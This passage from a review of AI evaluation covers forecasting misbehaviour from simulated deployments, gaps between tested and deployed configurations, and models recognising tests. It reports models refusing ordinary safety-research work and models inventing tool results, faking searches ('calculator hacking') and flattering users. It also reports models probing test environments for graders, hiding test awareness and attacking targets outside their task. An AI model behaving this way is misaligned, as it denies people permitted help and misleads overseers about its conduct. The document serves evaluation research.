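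| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation succeeded in the first row, where it gave warning of a threefold rise that nobody could have predicted from the previous model's record. The last row covers calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation underestimated this fault by a factor of 21. The main hypothesis would have failed even without it, because the simulation would still have been slightly behind on the rest.

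Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the faults that mattered, those whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times. Its forecast was closer than a forecast of no change for eight of those 11 faults, but for only three of the nine steadier ones. This is encouraging, but a developer learns which faults belong to which group only after release. Trusting the simulation only when it predicts a large change is not safe either. The largest change it predicted from GPT-5.2's actual rates was a sixfold fall in calculator hacking, which instead became three times as common.

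The registration history also affects how strong the evidence is. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they improved the simulation, and in April they registered new forecasts, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. The main hypothesis failed at every stage (p = 0.64, 0.20 and 0.66). A second hypothesis, that the simulation predicts rates better than the Challenging Prompts do, went from p = 0.13 to 0.006 and then to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say that the last figure does not count as confirmation. The first set of forecasts, the only one made before the release, passed neither test.

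### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the product runs. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by repeating the exercise after release, when they could take real conversations with GPT-5.4 and have it answer them again in the simulation. Any gap between the simulated and real rates must come from the simulated environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. The gap between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on conversations from before and after its release shows the effect of changes in what people ask.

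The two errors multiply:

$$\frac{r_c(X)}{r_c(X \to Y)} = \frac{r_c(X)}{r_c(X \to X)} \times \frac{r_c(X \to X)}{r_c(X \to Y)}$$

Suppose a fault occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 10 times in the simulation with new conversations, and 15 times in the simulation with old ones. The simulated environment lowers the forecast to a third of the real rate, but using old conversations raises it by half, so the forecast ends up at half the real rate. A forecast can therefore be accurate because two large errors happen to cancel.

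For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since changed. This result supports the method's central assumption, that last month's conversations can stand for next month's. It is less reassuring for anyone relying on a forecast before release, because the developer can measure the new model's environment error only after release. A developer could, however, first run the current model through the simulation and check whether the results match its known rates.

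The fault rate that a forecast should match changes over time. For the typical fault, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed the product's standing instructions during these periods, so changes in user behavior were not the only cause. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period of past use, and now think the most recent ones might have been better.

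### Simulating the tools

Many systems do more than write replies. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and sends requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. A simulation has to return a result for each of these actions. The results could come from live systems, but an untested model acting on those could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

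Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a model based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases. With all four aids, it did so in 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. A more capable judge might still notice differences, and so might the system under test. The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation on tasks it had originally done, and its rates of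 misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. This supports the simulated environment, which had been the main source of error in ChatGPT. It does not test a forecast for a new model, which may call tools that the old one never used. In that case, the record of the original task is less helpful.

### Faults too rare to sample

Some faults are so harmful that even a very low rate matters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it is absent from a random sample of one million is

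$$\left(1 - 10^{-7}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

A developer would therefore miss the failure nine times out of ten. If the product handled 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times on the first day.

A sample without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately $3/n$, the rule used for staged releases in the previous section. After a million conversations without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below three in a million. This limit is 30 times the true rate in this example. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the developer would need 30 million conversations.

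Zhao, as well as Williams and colleagues, suggests reducing the number of simulated conversations needed by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, then correcting for the difference. Suppose that the failure happens only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of the total, and that it occurs in one in 100,000 of those. A million simulated conversations about medicines would contain about ten failures, and multiplying the measured rate by 1% would give the correct overall rate of one in 10 million. Failures outside the chosen group would remain as hard to find as before, so the developer needs to know roughly which situations are dangerous. People learn this from hard, deliberately chosen prompts, which Williams and colleagues want to keep using alongside their simulation.

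Grader errors cause more trouble when the failure being tested for is rare. If a failure occurs in one reply out of ten million and the grader wrongly reports it in one out of 100,000, a random sample of a million replies will produce about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.1 real cases. People would have to read every flagged reply to find out whether any was real.

Unknown faults are even harder to catch, since no grader checks for them. The researchers later found that the audit in the third step would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4 they predicted that no new kind of fault would occur in more than about one reply in 35,000, and their audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample. The conclusion depends on the audit noticing any fault that appears at least ten times. The only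 evidence that it does is the calculator hacking case, and that fault was fairly common.

### New abilities, missing users and fallible graders

People adapt their requests to what a system can do. They don't ask a chatbot to manage a bank account it cannot access, so the old logs contain no such requests, and a simulation based on them cannot show what a model would do with the money. This resembles Steel's case of the irrigated village, where the project changed the behaviour on which the predictions rested. Williams and colleagues accept this point, and because all their models belong to one series, they warn against reading the results as evidence about a sudden jump in what a model can do. A developer could add invented requests for the new ability, or release it to a few users first and sample from their conversations, but in both cases the method is least informative about the part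 of the product that has changed most.

The ChatGPT study's logs also exclude business customers on the Enterprise plan, programmers who connect to the model directly, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. A hospital that uploads patients' records to the Enterprise version would be wrong to treat the forecast as its own failure rate. By Zhao's argument, it needs a forecast based on its own requests. If it has kept those requests, it could run the first two steps itself with any model it can buy.

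Outsiders without such records can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to publish what they wrote in return for free access to older versions of ChatGPT. They used 100,000 conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent logs. The forecasts were right about which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. When the graders could not read it, the average error for the dishonest kinds of fault rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

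The result is surprisingly good for conversations that were at least a year old. An outsider could use it to notice that a common fault has become several times more frequent, but not to check a developer's claim that the fault has fallen by a third. WildChat also came from users of OpenAI's product, so it may be a worse guide to how people use a competitor's.

The fifth step offers limited protection against faulty graders, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. If it overlooks half of all invented facts, both numbers will be half as large as they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. A consistent error like this does little harm to a prediction that a fault will become more common. The greater danger is that the grader will miss a larger share of a new model's faults than of the old one's. The graders for dishonesty rely on reading the model's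 reasoning, and Williams and colleagues expect that future models may reason less legibly or learn to conceal their intentions. The measured rate of dishonesty would then fall both in the simulation and in real use while the true rate stayed the same. People could detect this by checking a random sample of replies by hand, including replies that the grader passed.

OpenAI's employees developed the method, chose the faults, wrote the graders' instructions and judged the results, and the company benefits if people trust its forecasts. The public registration limits what they could adjust unnoticed, and they published the failure of their main hypothesis. But nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation without the private conversations. T-Tech also built a test from its own logs, but used it to track the quality of answers, not to predict rates of misbehaviour. An independent check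 would need another developer to publish its forecasts before a release, let an outside auditor measure the outcomes, and compare both with the forecast of no change. Each release adds only one change per fault, so several releases would be needed to show whether the simulation is reliably more accurate than last month's figures.

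## Whether the system tested is the system deployed

A benchmark score applies to one model in one harness on one date, and customers usually use a different combination. The four views disagree about how much this matters. Someone who only ranks systems can ignore the differences if they affect every system about equally, but evaluators who forecast failure rates have to reproduce the product closely, as OpenAI's worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 showed.

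Apart from having no users, a tested system can differ from a deployed one in at least six ways:

- The model snapshot is one particular version of the trained model. A developer can replace it and keep the product's name.
- The system prompt is standing text that the developer puts before every conversation. It can change the tone and length of answers, and sometimes their quality.
- Tools let a system run code or search the web, so it may solve problems that it could not solve by writing text alone.
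- Reasoning effort determines how long the model works before it answers. More effort usually gives better answers, but slower and more expensive ones.
- Safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and replies, can block answers that the model would otherwise give.
- Serving software runs the model on the provider's computers. It may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, and it may contain faults.

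Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code, its coding agent, perform worse in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to shorten long waits. Its own tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users complained, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it released code meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the code delete reasoning on every later turn, which left the agent forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting the length of replies. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

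None of these changes affected the API, the interface programmers use to connect to the model directly. A tester who ran a benchmark through the API in those weeks would have got the usual score while many users of Claude Code had a worse product.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reports that OpenAI's newest model had a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

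The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, in which the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that the model's developer designed for managing long conversations. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long.

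OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why these features matter, using results from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of its previous length. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so these settings determined whether Sol appeared far behind people or fairly close to them.

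For Astra, the effect of the harness also depends on reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures come from different levels of effort, max and high. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points, so no fixed correction converts a score on one into a score on the other. Changing the effort level moves the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about three on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages, so chance may explain the small differences in the Provider Adapter column.

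The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, because a model that can reuse its earlier thinking has less to redo.

ARC Prize says the Standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It says the Provider Adapter harness is for measuring how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

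Customers have a third question, which is how well the system they use would perform. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex retain reasoning and use compaction, so the Provider Adapter is the closer match for their users. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists the API, Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock as ways to get the model. A company that connects its own software to the API and leaves these settings off may have something closer to the Standard harness, which its engineers can check in an afternoon.

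Many customers also give the model tools, which neither harness provides. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, fight and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize warns that such results measure the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no such help. The run is therefore unsuitable for comparing Astra with people, but it may be the most relevant of the three for a customer whose system runs code.

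Mixing harnesses can also mislead people who only want a ranking. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which the outlet had itself printed, used scores from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

A shared harness avoids that mistake, but it ranks models fairly only if it holds them all back to a similar degree. The two settings were enough for OpenAI to claim that Sol outperformed Anthropic's Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that it uses one method without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. That is a reasonable defence, but OpenAI's experiment identified a real handicap, even though OpenAI benefits from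 higher scores. Showing that Sol is the better model would also require running Opus 5 with Anthropic's best settings. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses, clearly labelled, so readers can choose the comparison they need.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Evaluators sometimes change the configuration on purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. It reported in September 2026 that the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in some simulated runs.

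This kind of test shows what the model can do when nothing stops it, but not how often the public product does the same thing, because the product uses classifiers and possibly a later snapshot of the model. Evaluators still need the result, since attackers may get past the classifiers and the company may later loosen them. If the evaluators had left the classifiers on, they could not have told whether an attack failed because the model lacked the ability or because a classifier blocked it.

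The two kinds of test can be combined. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without safeguards completes a certain attack in 30% of attempts, and that the classifiers stop 99% of attempts. An attempt on the public product then succeeds 0.3% of the time. Even at that rate, a person who could make 500 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer would therefore need to know both percentages and how many attempts people can make before it closes their accounts.

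The result is misleading only if readers forget which configuration was tested. Users who read a headline about an unprotected model may think that their own chatbot will attack someone. A buyer who sees the product refuse a request may wrongly conclude that the model could not have carried it out.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and announced that an "experimental chat version" of it had scored 1417 on LMArena. Visitors to that website vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site ranks models by these votes.

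The version of Meta's model on the LMArena leaderboard was not the version people could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the released version to the leaderboard, and changed its policies. AiNews reports that the released version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

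Meta said that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that the entry had "Experimental" in its name and that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta had not told readers that the result did not apply to the free model. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models' documentation, separates the claims in Meta's announcement from the benchmark tables in its technical documentation, which is a sensible practice for any release.

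Testing many variants can inflate a score even when the company releases the winner. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that LMArena let some companies test several private variants at once without having to publish them, and that Meta did so just before releasing Llama 4. Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants, and chance shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points above the variants' true level. If the company publishes only that score, it will overstate the released model's quality.

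### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o update it released in the same month, so its trouble with that update had a different cause. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

The model was called GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI had already made five major updates to it in ChatGPT in under a year. OpenAI finished rolling out this update on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. People who used GPT-4o that week could have encountered three configurations, and a published score for GPT-4o would have applied to at most one of them.

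Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B test generally looked good. In the A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users in the trial liked the update.

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the fault, because one of its measures was how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI had added the same kind of feedback to the model's training. A model that learns to please people will probably do well on a measure of whether people are pleased. Testing the exact configuration that users will get removes one source of error, but the test will still miss a fault in a property that nobody measures.

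### Faults in the serving software

A product can also get worse without any change to the model or the prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long ones. Another occasionally caused models to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the software that translates code for Google's chips, sometimes excluded the most likely next word.

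The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic, it reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages were likely to go to the same one, so a few users had much worse service than average. Customers who reached the same model through Amazon or Google were mostly unaffected.

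Anthropic says that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. The fault's size suggests that it was hard to detect. If a model normally succeeds on 80% of items and every affected request fails, a fault in 0.8% of requests lowers its success rate to about 79.4%. The earlier example of a 500-item test has a margin of error of 3.5 points, and reducing that margin to the size of the drop would take about 15,000 items. At the rate of affected requests in the worst hour, success would fall to about 67%. A 500-item test would easily detect that drop, but only if someone ran it on the live servers during that hour.

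Engineers face a similar problem when they test one piece of the serving software by itself. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. A language-model agent rewrote the kernel for one layer of an image-recognition model. The new version was substantially faster when tested alone, but it made the whole system slower when it ran inside the full model.

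The new kernel was faster in the isolated test because the inputs had to come from slow main memory, and it was better at fetching them. In the full model, the previous layer had just left those inputs in the fast cache, so the original kernel was already quick and the improvement disappeared. Zeng and colleagues also describe kernels that read beyond their own block of memory. Such a kernel may pass an isolated test because the neighbouring memory happens to be readable, then crash in deployment.

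This study is about speed, and the reversal is a single example, so it doesn't show how often benchmark scores mislead people about the quality of answers. The method Zeng and colleagues used does suggest a remedy. They screened candidates with isolated tests, which took little computation, but accepted a kernel only if it made the complete model faster on its real workload. All ten of the language models they tried ran faster as a result, although the comparison was with largely unoptimised code. The remedy is harder to apply to products, because a company cannot rerun its customers' activity at will as it can a kernel's workload.

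### Checking which model a service runs

Customers who use a model through another company's API cannot inspect that company's servers. But if the model's developer has published the weights, they can run a reference copy themselves and compare its answers with the API's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the API and the reference copy have the same probability of giving any particular answer.

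The test needs several answers to each prompt, because a language model normally gives a different answer each time. In the main simulations, the researchers used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts and collected about ten continuations of each from both sources. To compare two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both have the same token, a word or piece of a word:

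$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length of an answer, and the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages of this count:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

The first average is over pairs of answers from the reference model $P$, the second over pairs from the service $Q$, and the third over pairs with one answer from each. Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a reference answer and a service answer also match in 12 on average, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, which suggests that the sources differ.

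To check whether a value of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers, deal them into two new piles and recalculate the statistic. Repeating this many times shows what values to expect when the piles don't really differ. If the original value is higher than 99% of the values from the shuffles, the tester rejects the null hypothesis at the 1% level.

In simulations, the researchers altered models by quantizing them (storing the weights less precisely) or by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. The test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%), but it detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often. It nearly always detected a switch to a different model, except when both models came from the Llama family.

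Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine companies offering versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights as references and flagged a service only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 0.3 false alarms would be expected. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this connection in the paper and published their code, so others can repeat the audit.

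A flagged service differs from the reference but isn't necessarily worse. On a set of coding problems, the statistical distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Still, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found more serious limits. It considered providers that might answer some requests with the advertised model and others with a cheaper one. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was often close to 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate in that experiment. The study also found large distances between copies of the same model from reputable providers, apparently because they used different serving software. Detecting such a difference is a correct result for a customer who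 only wants to know whether the answers have changed, but a customer who cites it as evidence that the provider swapped the model may be wrong.

For models such as Astra, outsiders have no published weights to use as a reference, but they can still compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. This would show that something had changed since a benchmark run, but not what had changed or whether the benchmarked service matched the system the developer tested.

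### What would settle it for one product

A reader can compare a tested system with a deployed one only if somebody publishes the configuration of both. ARC Prize's policy is a good example for the tested system. Under it, ARC Prize publishes a file for each model with the name, reasoning levels and token limits, declares any tools, labels the harness and provides replays of the games. Individual results can depart from the policy, so it helps to check both. The policy caps a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table above cost more.

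Companies publish much less about the deployed system than about the tested one. Some will not want to reveal their system prompts or safeguard details, since attackers could use them. They could instead publish a version number that changes whenever any of the six components changes. Customers would then know when a benchmark score was out of date, though not which component had changed.

The other requirement is to run the same suite repeatedly on the live service, through the route customers use. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. How often to run them depends on the smallest decline that matters. Suppose a product succeeds on 80% of a 500-item suite and a new system prompt lowers that to 77%. The difference between one run before the change and one run after has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a three-point drop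 could easily be chance. With seven daily runs on each side, the standard error falls below one point, and the decline would be clear within a week.

An outside auditor could do the same through ordinary customer accounts and publish the results beside the company's version numbers. If the score fell when the version number changed, the company could undo the change and run the suite again, much as Anthropic removed lines from its system prompt to find the one that caused the harm. If the score fell without a version change, the company would check the serving software first.

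## Whether systems behave the same when they recognise a test

A benchmark run on exactly the configuration that customers use can still give a misleading result, because a language model may recognise the test and behave differently.

A model may be able to tell a test from real use, it may say that it is being tested, and it may act differently as a result. Discussions of evaluation awareness often merge these three things, but any of them can occur without the others. Some models identify tests when asked but never mention them unprompted, and some mention a possible test and then do the task as usual.

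How far this distorts a test result depends on two differences. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model takes the situation for a test, and $b$ the share of real uses in which it does so. Suppose it misbehaves at rate $r_1$ when it suspects a test and at rate $r_0$ when it does not. If nothing else differs between test and use, then

$$\text{rate in test} - \text{rate in use} = (a-b)(r_1-r_0)$$

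A hypothetical model classifies its input as a likely test in 90% of test runs and 5% of real uses. It misbehaves 0.2% of the time when it makes that classification and 2% of the time otherwise. It therefore misbehaves in 0.38% of test runs and 1.91% of real uses, so the test understates the real rate by a factor of about five. The two rates would be equal if the model made that classification equally often in both settings, or if the classification did not affect its behaviour.

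### Recognising a test when asked

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript of a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models distinguished tests from real use with accuracy well above chance.

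Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's production conversations with its runs on traditional tests, which ranged from competition mathematics and coding to scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat. They used three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete record and classified it as a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Another monitor searched for "metagaming", or reasoning about how people are overseeing the model.

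| Measure | Production | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasons about its oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Simulated deployments, which continue real conversations, stayed within a factor of 2.6 of production on all three measures. The detector relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It detected ordinary capability tests as easily as alignment tests. In production, its false alarms mostly came from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

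The detector was asked directly and could read the whole record, while the working model had neither advantage, so these figures do not mean that GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of its tests as tests while working on them. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat spontaneous mentions as a lower bound on awareness and recognition on request as probably closer to an upper bound. For the alignment tests with the most mentions, $a$ could therefore lie between about 27% and nearly 100%.

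### When a model says nothing

Some developers now check whether their tests are realistic by comparing how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a check on Beam, the company's first openly released model. Another model searched Beam's reasoning and answers for statements that Beam was being tested. On most of Reflection's safety tests, these statements were about as common as on deployment prompts, although the deployment prompts came from the public WildChat collection and not from live traffic. The exception was a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which Reflection thinks may help it resist.

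Reflection cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of the test. Beam's behaviour elsewhere in the report supports this. In one biology test, Beam was one of the two models that searched their working environment most actively for files such as graders or expected answers, though they found nothing useful. In another, it often assumed that a plausible plan would be enough because the evaluator would not carry it out. Those submissions earned little or no credit, so acting on a guess about the grader can also lower a score.

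A newer model can recognise tests more often when asked but mention them less often unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute in the system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after each interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the test settings, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The rate of spontaneous mention fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the same two models, so that measure alone would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

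Donnelly and colleagues therefore tried to find out whether researchers could detect unspoken recognition inside a model. They built what the field calls a model organism, a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. The work had three stages:

1. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company. According to these documents, the company's models put a section sign (§) in their answer whenever they believe they are being tested.
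2. They trained the model to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning, but to keep putting the sign in its answers. The sign then served as a label for each answer.
3. They applied several methods of reading a model's internal activity, and checked whether these could predict the sign before it appeared.

None of the methods consistently did better than chance. They included ten linear probes, which measure the model's activity along a particular direction, and a second model trained to answer questions about that activity.

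The result depends on whether the sign accurately labels when the model has recognised a test. The sign behaved as intended on many tests. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU's exam questions and in 14.8% of answers to WildChat prompts. On a set of harmful requests, it rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation. But on simulated tasks that test whether a model would act as an insider threat, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of runs even with that prompt. Since the prompt had told the model that it was being evaluated, the sign's absence can hardly mean that the model failed to notice, and a faulty label would make a good detector look bad. The study is still a reason not to rely on such detectors yet, especially since this model depended on conspicuous cues that should have been easy to find.

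### Suspicion from the task and from the surroundings

A model may suspect a test because of what someone asks it to do, such as changing another model's values, or because its surroundings seem artificial, such as when a tool is implausibly convenient. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, call these task-driven and environment-driven awareness. They tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls.

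If real use contains the same tasks, only environment-driven awareness makes behaviour in the test differ from behaviour in deployment. A model that suspects a test because of the task alone will be just as suspicious when a real colleague asks for the same thing, so $a$ equals $b$. In the invented example, a model that suspected a test 90% of the time in both settings would misbehave at a rate of 0.38% in both. Artificial surroundings exist only in the test, so they raise $a$ and leave $b$ unchanged.

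This condition is hard to meet. Many of the risks that alignment tests cover arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably do not yet give to models, which would leave no real use to compare with the tests. If a company later gave a model such work, the model might find months of earlier records in its files and stop suspecting a test, which would lower $b$.

To isolate the effect of the environment, Souly and colleagues took tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code and had Petri re-create them inside a close imitation of that product. They then showed models a real record and a re-created one and asked which was the test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. All the models recognised the audits more easily when these contained opportunities for sabotage, and their explanations often cited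 the high stakes. The tasks therefore still contained clues, even though the imitation had removed most of those in the environment.

Across the sabotage scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. These mentions were often passing thoughts, and the model then did the task and later treated the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not read its reasoning.

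The institute found no confirmed sabotage, though Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when highly confident of not being caught. They did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. One anecdote from outside the tests suggests that the tests did not create these refusals. When one of the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to format some text describing the scenarios, it declined on the grounds that the research involved deception.

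### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Studies of evaluation awareness disagree on whether systems behave the same when they recognise a test, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use different methods.

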